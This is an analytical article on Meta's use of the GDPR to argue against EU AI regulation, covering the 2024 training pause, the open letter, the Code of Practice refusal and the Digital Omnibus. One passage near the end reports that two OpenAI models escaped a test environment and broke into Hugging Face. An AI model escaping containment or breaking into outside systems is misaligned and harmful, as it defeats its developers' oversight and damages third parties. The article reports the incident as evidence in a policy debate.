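# How Meta and Other Large Technology Companies Use the GDPR to Argue Against EU Rules on AI

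## The two laws and the three arguments

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, has argued since 2024 that the European Union should loosen, delay or drop some of its rules on artificial intelligence. Much of its case rests on its experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Other companies have joined in at times. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that build or use AI. Different authorities enforce the two laws, and a company that trains a large AI model on Europeans' data has to satisfy both.

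### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A company may process such information only if it has one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Three of these recur in Meta's disputes, namely consent, contract and legitimate interest. Contract covers processing that a company needs to perform an agreement with the person. Legitimate interest covers processing that is necessary for an interest of the company or a third party, unless the person's own interests or fundamental rights override that interest.

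Consent is opt-in. A person must agree through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so someone who does nothing has not consented. People can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Under legitimate interest, the company may start using people's data without asking, so someone who does nothing is included. People can object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. When a service has millions of users, many will never open a privacy form, so the choice between these two legal bases largely determines how much data the company gets.

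The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the conditions for relying on legitimate interest in July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. The ruling, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), concerned Meta's practice of combining Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. Meta had to tell users what interest it was pursuing and process only the data strictly necessary for it. Even then, Meta could not rely on legitimate interest if the users' rights outweighed its own interest. The necessity test is demanding because processing fails it if a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. Weighing users' rights against a company's interest is a matter of judgement, so two competent regulators can disagree about the same facts.

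Even with a valid legal basis, a company must comply with purpose limitation, which requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not later use them in incompatible ways. If it wants to reuse data for a new purpose without consent, Article 6(4) obliges it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards in place. The question of compatibility arises as soon as a social network uses its archive as training material, because someone who captioned a holiday photo for friends years ago was not thinking of a language model. Social media posts also contain a good deal of data that reveal such things as health, religion or political opinions, which Article 9 generally prohibits companies from processing unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

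### One lead regulator for the whole EU

National authorities enforce the GDPR, but a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. This arrangement is called the one-stop shop. Meta's main establishment is in Ireland, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

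However, the DPC does not decide alone. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may raise objections. If the regulators cannot agree, the DPC refers the disputed points to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The DPC must follow the Board's decision on those points when it issues the final decision. A national authority that sees an urgent need can also impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board to order final ones, as the EDPB (2023) explained when Norway's regulator did this to Meta.

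Meta's main dispute under the GDPR before 2024 was over the legal basis for targeted advertising, and it went through nearly all of these stages. Shortly before the law began to apply, Meta stopped relying on consent and told users that advertising was part of their contract with Facebook and Instagram. Two users complained on 25 May 2018, the first day the law applied. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the DPC's draft decisions faulted Meta for poor transparency but accepted that it could in principle rely on the contract. Ten of the 47 other authorities objected, and the Board sided with them on the contract question in December 2022. The DPC then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interest, according to the Irish law firm William Fry. In July the Court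 ruled that Meta could not claim a legitimate interest in personalised advertising without users' consent, Fortune (2023) reported. Meta then turned to consent, and in November the DPC, on the Board's instruction, banned it from using either of the earlier bases for behavioural advertising. In a separate case in May 2023, the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, again after the Board had intervened, as the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) describes. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) still ranks this fine as the largest, and it makes up about a sixth of the €7.1 billion in fines that the survey counts since 2018.

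Meta has a fair complaint about this history. Its lead regulator, the DPC, thought the contract basis was valid, and the decision that it was not came more than four and a half years after the complaints against Meta. In the transfers case, the EDPB instructed the DPC to add a fine after other authorities objected to a draft without one. A company that relied on the DPC's view would have been wrong both times. But Meta caused some of the delay in the advertising dispute. The EDPB justified the emergency procedure partly by Meta's failure to show that it had complied with the December 2022 orders. By the end of 2023, the law on the advertising question had belatedly become reasonably clear, but it was still unsettled whether legitimate interest could support training AI models.

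### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Much of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. Meta's objections mostly concern the part on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based.

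All such providers have four basic duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

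Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. If the argument fails, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and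 its infrastructure against theft and misuse.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can demand information, request access to a model, require risk mitigation, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, although the European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its first choice. Providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*.

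A provider of a general-purpose model therefore answers to a single enforcer in Brussels for these duties. No lead regulator drafts a decision that other regulators can contest. Disagreements between the Irish regulator and its counterparts in other member states may have harmed Meta under the GDPR, but they don't by themselves give it reason to expect the same problem under these rules.

The Code of Practice adds no duties to these for companies that don't sign it. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate,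 so providers that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. This does not give them a formal presumption of conformity, which Article 53 reserves for European harmonised standards, but they may rely on a code until such a standard appears. A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The Commission promises signatories of the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

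Both laws are also changing. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and several other digital laws. Its AI part became law in July 2026, but the GDPR part had not reached the final negotiations between Parliament and governments by October, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The AI part mainly postpones the rules for high-risk uses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out, while the text was still under negotiation, that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

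### Three separate arguments

Meta's criticism of these laws contains three claims, which its statements often run together.

1. Unpredictable application: companies cannot tell in advance what the rules permit, because regulators decide slowly, disagree with each other or change course.
2. Overreach: the rules demand more than the risks justify, or more than the underlying law provides for.
3. Entrenchment: the rules strengthen incumbents, the companies already powerful in a market, because these can bear the costs of compliance and smaller rivals cannot.

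None of these arguments follows from the others. The threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, is about as clear as a legal rule can be, since a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, yet a critic may reasonably think that it covers models that endanger nobody. The outcome of the balancing test for legitimate interest is hard to predict, but someone who finds the test maddening in practice may still think that it requires the right thing, and want only faster and more consistent answers.

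The entrenchment argument is about relative costs, so the size of the burden alone cannot establish it. A rule that cost every provider the same share of its revenue could be very expensive and still leave competition between them much as it was. A modest fixed cost, such as documents that take the same staff time whoever writes them, is easier for a large company to absorb, even if the rule is clear and well justified. The AI Act's extra duties begin at a level of computation that few small companies can afford, so most small companies avoid them. But the ceiling on fines can be a larger share of turnover for small providers. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30%. Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate, so a small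 provider could be fined less than this maximum.

The three arguments also have different remedies. Unpredictability calls for quicker decisions and common guidance, while overreach calls for narrower rules. The obvious remedy for entrenchment is relief for small companies, which would not help Meta. Each argument therefore needs its own evidence. A regulator's delay in one case, for example, is poor evidence that a different rule goes too far.

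It also matters which law a dispute arose under, because the GDPR and the AI Act are easy to confuse. The 2024 dispute over AI training arose under the GDPR. Meta's statement *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) explained that the company had planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interest, and had paused at the DPC's request. The pause came on 14 June, nearly seven weeks before the AI Act entered into force. The open letter that followed, which Meta signed with SAP, Spotify and others, was also primarily about data protection, and heise's *Open letter* warned readers against taking it for an attack on the AI Act.

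The 2025 dispute concerned the AI Act itself. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reported at the time. No regulator had ordered Meta to do or stop anything, and the AI Office could not yet fine it. The first dispute is mainly about unpredictability, and the second is mainly about overreach. The entrenchment argument is older than both disputes and goes back to early remarks about the GDPR by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

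## Unpredictable application: the 2024 training pause and the open letter

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on content that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram across the EU. The DPC reviewed the first correspondence and found a number of problems with the plan, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta continued its preparations and, from 22 May, sent Europeans more than two billion in-app notifications and emails linking to an objection form, as Fratta wrote on 10 June. Users had until 26 June to object, after which training would begin, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*.

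In early June noyb, a Vienna privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries and urged the authorities to stop Meta's AI training before it started. The group argued that Meta had no secure legal basis for the training, and that purpose limitation also ruled it out because people who joined Facebook years ago had not signed up for it (Meyer, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*). Meta replied that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data and that its own objection form was easier to find and use than theirs.

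On 14 June, twelve days before the deadline, Meta paused its training plan. It said the DPC had asked it to do so on behalf of the other European authorities, and complained that these authorities had known of the plan since March. The DPC welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause". Both descriptions are accurate, because the DPC made a request but issued no order. Kelly and O'Shea noted on the legal site JD Supra that the DPC had not needed section 134, the Irish provision that lets it seek an urgent court order. But the DPC had fined Meta €1.2 billion a year earlier, so Meta had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

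Meta also said it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because without local information it could offer people there only "a second-rate experience".

### The article and the open letter

Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, founder of the Swedish streaming company Spotify, made the general case against the regulators in The Economist on 21 August. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), they wrote that the EU's privacy authorities were causing delay and could not agree on how the GDPR should apply. The article and Meta's June statement together make roughly the following argument.

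1. European regulators disagree about how the GDPR applies to AI training.
2. This disagreement, and not any breach of the law, stopped Meta's training.
3. Without European data, Meta's AI is not worth launching in Europe.
4. Europeans therefore go without technology that people elsewhere have.

The article also mentioned a second product that Meta was withholding from the EU, its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which can understand images. The article cited only "the current regulatory uncertainty" and did not explain the connection. A model trained entirely on non-European data could be released in Europe whether or not Meta was allowed to train on European posts. Perhaps Meta feared that regulators would treat a finished model as containing personal data, in which case releasing it would raise separate GDPR questions. That worry would be reasonable, but it is different from the worry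 about second-rate products.

The open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024) followed on 19 September. Its 49 signatories included Zuckerberg, Ek, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the heads of SAP, Ericsson, Klarna and thyssenkrupp, founders of small AI companies, and several academics. They wrote that regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable" and that interventions by the data protection authorities had created huge uncertainty about which data companies could use for training. They asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" and for a modern interpretation of the GDPR that would keep its underlying values.

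The signatories also asked for rules "enabling the use of European data", which is a demand for a particular outcome as well as for consistency. A uniform rule that companies must get consent before training on people's posts would end the uncertainty just as well, though Meta would presumably have liked it less. Evidence that regulators contradict each other supports the request for harmonised decisions but not the request for permissive ones, which needs a separate argument about how the training affects people's privacy and how much good comes of it.

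GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* noted that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, told GZERO Media that Meta was the only big name in AI among the signatories and that the letter gave no details of the alleged inconsistency. The other AI companies' absence is weak evidence about the GDPR, since the letter concentrated on open models, which were a higher priority for Meta than for its rivals. The many industrial signatories are also weak evidence. When Meyer asked Ericsson what problems it was having with AI regulation itself, the company declined to comment and pointed to a post by its chief executive about Europe falling behind.

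### The Board's opinion and the resumption

In the same month as the letter, the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on the training and deployment of AI models, to get a common European answer. The Board issued the opinion in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest could in principle be a legal basis for developing a model, but gave only general criteria and left national authorities to apply them case by case.

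Meta said that the Board had "affirmed" that its original approach met its legal obligations, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in April 2025, but the Board had not ruled on Meta's plan. Meta also revised that plan. It sent the DPC new documents in February 2025 and made further changes after the DPC had collected comments from the other authorities. Users got longer notice and a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and in every European country. Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output. But Meta was right on the point that mattered most to it, because the Board had not insisted on opt-in consent.

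On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne also sided with Meta, refusing the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia an injunction against the training. After the summary examination usual in urgent cases, the judges found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The ruling strengthens Meta's case, although a national court's preliminary view does not bind regulators or courts in other countries. Meta planned to start the training on 27 May, almost a year after the pause.

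The DPC required Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working and expected the report in October 2025. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, Meta's report is now due only once the company has completed a training run with European data. The DPC also states there that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training, and that this is true of all the DPC's engagements of this kind. Two years after the pause, Meta's lead regulator was not stopping the training but had not decided that it was lawful.

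### Regulators did disagree

Schrems, whose complaints had helped bring about the pause, conceded the first premise. "They are absolutely right that there are conflicting views from the DPAs," he told Meyer, referring to the data protection authorities. He added that some of their guidelines showed no understanding of how language models work. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, gave GZERO Media the example of web scraping (the automated copying of public web pages). The GDPR is unclear on the practice, and the Dutch and French authorities had reached slightly different conclusions about it. Meta's plan raised a somewhat different question because it concerned posts on the company's own services, but the balancing test for legitimate interest leaves similar room for disagreement in both cases.

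Britain is a rough comparison because it kept an almost identical copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has one regulator, where the EU has dozens. Meta also paused training there in June 2024, but resumed by mid-September after promising the regulator that it would make opting out easier for users. The EU pause lasted nearly four times as long. Since the law was nearly the same, the need to coordinate many authorities seems a likely cause. But the British regulator had not given full approval either, so dealing with a single authority got Meta a faster answer, though not a much more certain one.

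The delay in the EU lasted eleven and a half months. The DPC took about three months to ask the Board for an opinion, and the Board took about three more. The GDPR gives the Board eight weeks, which it can extend by six. Meta then took until February to revise its documents, and the review of those lasted until May. Coordination between regulators therefore accounts for perhaps half of the delay, or more if one counts the consultation in spring 2025.

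The process seems to have become more orderly since. Microsoft's LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train on its European members' data from early November. The DPC asked for changes much like those it had asked of Meta, LinkedIn cut back the data it would use, and the DPC saw no need to intervene further. LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting. But in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into how Elon Musk's X used Europeans' data to train generative AI. The inquiry weakens Meta's 2024 claim that regulators had singled it out.

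The Data Protection Commission (DPC) can also be blunt. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages to which users had given AI agents access. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the regulator declared that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies, which it did not name, had committed not to do it. The DPC reached this result within weeks, and any developer can now read in the statement where the limit is.

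Most of the detail, however, comes out of private discussions. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes its supervision as a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence a product before launch. This is probably quicker than the procedure over Meta's advertising, which took more than four years, but it produces no binding precedent. A company that has not been through the process must rely on short public summaries to work out what the DPC would ask of it, and one that has can still face enforcement later.

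### What stopped the training

The second premise is harder to accept as Zuckerberg and Ek stated it. They were right that nobody had found Meta in breach of the law, but training had not yet begun. A regulator that doubts whether a company has a legal basis can act before a violation occurs.

The DPC's account also gives reasons for the pause that are unrelated to disagreements among regulators. The DPC had identified problems with Meta's plan and told Meta about them before the pause. Meta's later changes suggest what some of these problems were. For instance, if Meta had to make its objection forms work in every European country, the forms presumably had not worked everywhere before. Meta itself says that the DPC made its request on behalf of the European authorities collectively. These authorities agreed that Meta should wait, but they had no shared test for deciding when it could go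 ahead.

Disagreement among the regulators therefore explains the length of the pause better than its cause. This is important for Meta's wider case because regulators who agreed from the outset might have cleared the plan in weeks, but they might equally have demanded the same safeguards, or consent.

### Whether Meta needed European posts

Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, nine months after saying that it could not do so without the posts at issue in the dispute. It announced only in April that it would resume the training it had paused, with a start date of 27 May, so the version launched in March cannot have been trained on those posts.

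The data may still be useful. Models may well handle regional idioms and local references better if they have seen how people write on Facebook, and the March assistant may have been somewhat second-rate, as Meta predicted. But neither the June statement nor the August article included any measurement of the difference, and Meta's other services and the open web also contain a great deal of European text. This leaves the claim that European posts would improve the product by an unknown amount, which is much weaker than the claim that Europeans could not have the product without them.

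Meyer reported in September 2024 that X had also stopped training on Europeans' data and that LinkedIn was not attempting it, yet both kept offering their AI features in Europe. LinkedIn is the better comparison, because X had trained on European posts before it stopped, and its models may still have benefited from them. Meta argued that a model without European knowledge did not justify the launch. Meta was entitled to make that commercial judgement, but the GDPR did not require it.

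If the DPC's new timetable makes Meta's report due after the first completed training run with European data, apparently no such run had finished when the DPC described the arrangement in its annual report. Meta may have had technical reasons for this, but the delay fits poorly with Zuckerberg and Ek's warning that Europe had no time to spare.

Europeans waited nine months longer than they otherwise might have for an assistant that people in the United States already had, and European developers faced losing a free model that could work with images. The conclusion that Europeans lose is true of the products, but it omits that in exchange they got more time to object and an objection form that worked. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much people value control over their old posts, and no one in the dispute produced evidence on that.

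### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may now settle the matter by legislation. In the GDPR half of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed Article 88c, which would allow companies to use personal data for AI training on the basis of legitimate interest. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the idea in February 2026 on condition that lawmakers added safeguards.

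The member states, which negotiate in the Council, then changed their minds. Their draft of 15 April explicitly opposed the article, and Agence Europe's headline was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, had reopened the question, as noyb's *KI* (2026) describes. On 21 October the Council adopted a position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

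Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that the clause would let companies train on personal data where this is in their legitimate interest, even without first replacing names and other identifiers. Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis, and people would keep a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) gives a quite different account, calling the result "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would assume a company's interest outweighs people's rights whenever AI is involved, including for people who were never the company's customers and for data that are decades old. noyb adds that the safeguards named in the clause are existing duties. Schrems also objects that the change would mainly benefit the companies that already hold the most data.

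The two readings of the clause have different consequences for Meta's complaint that the GDPR is applied unpredictably. If the existing test for legitimate interest stays in place, regulators can still disagree about its outcome, and the clause would add little to what the Board said in 2024. If the law presumes that AI training passes the test, companies gain much more certainty, but only because the law protects people less. A middle option would be to keep the balancing test and have the Board publish detailed, binding examples of training that passes and fails. This would address Meta's complaint more directly than either version of the clause.

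noyb says that Germany supported the change, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections that Rudl describes mostly concern cookie banners, so Germany may have opposed the package without opposing the AI clause.

Parliament has not yet taken a position, and its members disagree about how far to loosen the law. They have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores the amendments by their effect on privacy, gives the Greens +17 and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Until they produce a law, Meta's training remains subject to the same balancing test as in 2024.

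## Overreach: the refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta's second dispute, over the AI Act, began while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Meta and Google both criticised the drafts in February 2025. An industry paper from about that time, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, gives more detailed objections. It is in the German parliament's lobby register but names no author, so it may not reflect Meta's position. The paper responds to the second of four planned drafts and accuses the drafters of reviving ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. Most of its complaints are about copyright, compulsory external risk assessments, and the disclosure of details about models and their training.

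The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign it. According to Euronews (Kroet, 2025), he said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant. A fair way to test the claim is to compare the final Code with the Act on the measures that industry had contested in the drafts.

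### Copyright, outside evaluation and disclosure

According to the publishers' association STM (2025), the copyright policy that the AI Act requires from every provider must cover opt-outs, which copyright owners use to reserve their works from text and data mining. The Code turns this requirement into instructions. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), signatories may not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls when they crawl the web, and they must exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. They must also reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output. The Act mentions no list of pirate sites, so the Code adds detail, but most of it describes what a company that crawls the web would have to do to obey copyright law.

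The drafters gave way to industry on one point but tightened other rules. The industry paper had objected to checks on datasets that companies acquire from third parties, and Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* notes that the final text does not require signatories to check whether these datasets are lawful. Signatories must now implement safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works, where the previous draft had required only reasonable efforts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* also found that the ban on circumventing technical barriers had broadened.

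The Brussels think tank Bruegel joined industry in criticising the copyright chapter. It called the third draft unnecessarily restrictive and singled out the measure on respecting machine-readable opt-outs. But the duty to respect opt-outs is in Article 53 of the Act, so anyone who objects that it deprives AI models of data is mainly objecting to the Act and the copyright directive behind it.

Kaplan has a better case on outside evaluation, because the final Code turns something the Act left optional into a commitment. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but the Act does not require outsiders to do it, and a recital mentions independent external testing only as one option. Under the Code, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless, for example, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable.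 This may well be a sensible rule, since a company that evaluates its own model has an interest in the result.

The industry paper objected to disclosing exact parameter counts and details of computing infrastructure and energy use. Annex XI of the Act itself requires providers to document the number of parameters, the training compute and the energy consumption. The Act also requires a public summary of training data, and the AI Office wrote the template for it separately from the Code. Meta later complained that this template required commercially sensitive information and exceeded what lawmakers had intended. Meta may be right, but refusing to sign the Code does not exempt it from the template.

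"Far beyond the scope" is therefore an exaggeration for these measures, although the Code does go further than the Act on outside evaluation.

Kaplan's other ground, legal uncertainty, also has some support. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* notes that signatories must still check their copyright policy against the national laws that implement EU rules. A company could therefore follow the Code and still lose a copyright case in one member state. But a company that refuses to sign faces the same national laws and must also work out what other evidence of compliance the AI Office will accept. Refusing therefore probably leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty than signing would have.

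### What refusal costs

The Act's duties bind Meta whether or not it signs, but refusing puts it at a disadvantage in how it must prove compliance and how the regulator treats it. When the Commission published the first signatures, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

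The Code is voluntary, but it may also affect companies that haven't signed it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This is an informed reading, though not an official one. If it is accurate, it strengthens Meta's complaint, because anything in the Code that exceeds the Act would also apply to companies that declined to sign. Outside evaluation is the obvious example. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators. However, asking about access does not amount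 to requiring it, and a company fined for breaching the Code alone would have a strong case in court.

### The companies that signed

Meta's main American rivals all signed at least part of the Code. OpenAI announced its decision before Kaplan's statement and called the Code a workable way to meet EU rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. On the day of Meta's refusal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign, and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Anthropic also signed. So did the French developer Mistral, although it and other European companies had asked the EU earlier that summer to delay the AI Act by two years, a request the Commission declined.

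xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to Meta's position. It called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and described other requirements as profoundly detrimental to innovation, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Yet it still signed the chapter on safety and security.

These signatures make it hard to argue that a developer of advanced models cannot operate under the Code, but they do not prove that the Code stays within the Act. A company may sign a document it considers excessive to have an easier relationship with the regulator, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI's choice shows that Meta could have rejected only the chapters it objected to. Meta rejected all three, which suggests that its disagreement went beyond particular measures.

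Meta has also been reluctant to accept outside review in the United States. In June 2026, it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its AI for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). European law can therefore explain only part of Meta's reluctance.

### The submission of October 2025

In a 31-page submission on the planned Digital Omnibus, dated 14 October 2025, Meta (2025) asked the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act and rewrite it during the pause. Meta wanted the revised Act to have narrower high-risk rules, fewer national enforcers and no Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. Meta, which sells smart glasses, also wanted relief for AI wearables from a rule on replaceable batteries.

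In July, Kaplan objected on Meta's behalf that the Code went beyond the Act, which implies that the Act was the proper limit. By October, Meta was objecting to the Act's own rules, demanding the deletion of Chapter V and writing that guidance and targeted reform could not repair them. The two objections are compatible, but showing that the Code exceeds the Act does not show that the Act is excessive.

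Meta's case against Chapter V goes roughly as follows.

1. Lawmakers added the chapter late, after the Commission's impact assessment had closed, and without calculating what it would cost.
2. The threshold of 10^25 operations measures computation, which is a poor guide to danger.
3. The duties rely on evaluation standards that do not yet exist.
4. The most immediate risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses and leave the underlying models alone.

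The first point is a fair criticism of the process. The remedy is a proper assessment, which might support the rules or count against them. Meta estimates that the duties could cost millions of euros and require tens of full-time technical staff for each model release, but the submission does not show how Meta arrived at these figures.

The second point is partly right. A huge model for translation may be harmless, as Meta says, while a small one built for propaganda may not be. Meta also calls the threshold unmeasurable, citing AI Office guidelines that accept a 30% margin of error. An error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. A model estimated at 5 × 10^25 operations would still be far above it if the true figure were 30% lower. Meta's technical examples are also muddled. It cites Stanford's S1 model as evidence that a system can reason well with less computation when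 answering, but S1 relies on test-time scaling, which uses more computation at that stage. S1 is better evidence that developers can cheaply add reasoning to a model someone else has already trained. That is a problem for a threshold based on training compute, and a reason to supplement it with tests of what models can do.

The complaint about missing standards is stronger. Article 55 requires evaluation by "standardised protocols", but the science of evaluating advanced models is immature. The Code that Meta refused to sign is one way of coping with this, because it can change as methods improve.

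The fourth point is the most important to the argument, because Chapter V would be unnecessary if all serious risks arose in use. Meta added that the systemic risks which had prompted the chapter "have not materialised". That claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. The harm began in the developer's own testing rather than in a customer's use of the models, so rules for deployers would have done little. The episode shows that regulating uses alone leaves a gap. It does not show that Chapter V would have prevented the break-in, since *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers such incidents.

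The second half of the submission is about data protection. Meta wanted Article 1 of the GDPR to name innovation and economic interests as objectives alongside data protection, and it wanted regulators to consider them when enforcing the law. It also proposed that a central EU body, overseen by the Court of Justice, interpret the GDPR, and that each company deal with a single regulator for all its processing in the EU. Finally, it wanted companies to be able to rely on any of the GDPR's legal bases for cookies, which generally require consent today.

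Meta argued that legitimate interest can protect people better than consent, because a company relying on it must provide safeguards, whereas one that has obtained consent has little incentive to do more. The argument has some merit, since many people click through consent banners without reading them. But under legitimate interest the company itself first judges whether its interests outweigh other people's rights, and in 2023 the Court had rejected Meta's judgement on advertising. Like the open letter of 2024, the submission combines requests for consistent rules and for more permissive ones. A central interpreter would address consistency, while a new economic objective in Article 1 would mainly serve to make the rules more permissive.

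### Whether the GDPR's faults carry over

Meta's main complaint about the GDPR's enforcement is that too many authorities interpret the same law. That complaint does not apply to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the AI Office alone enforces. Meta wants to delete Chapter V, which contains these rules, even though it already provides much of what Meta wants elsewhere, namely one enforcer at EU level and a single point of contact.

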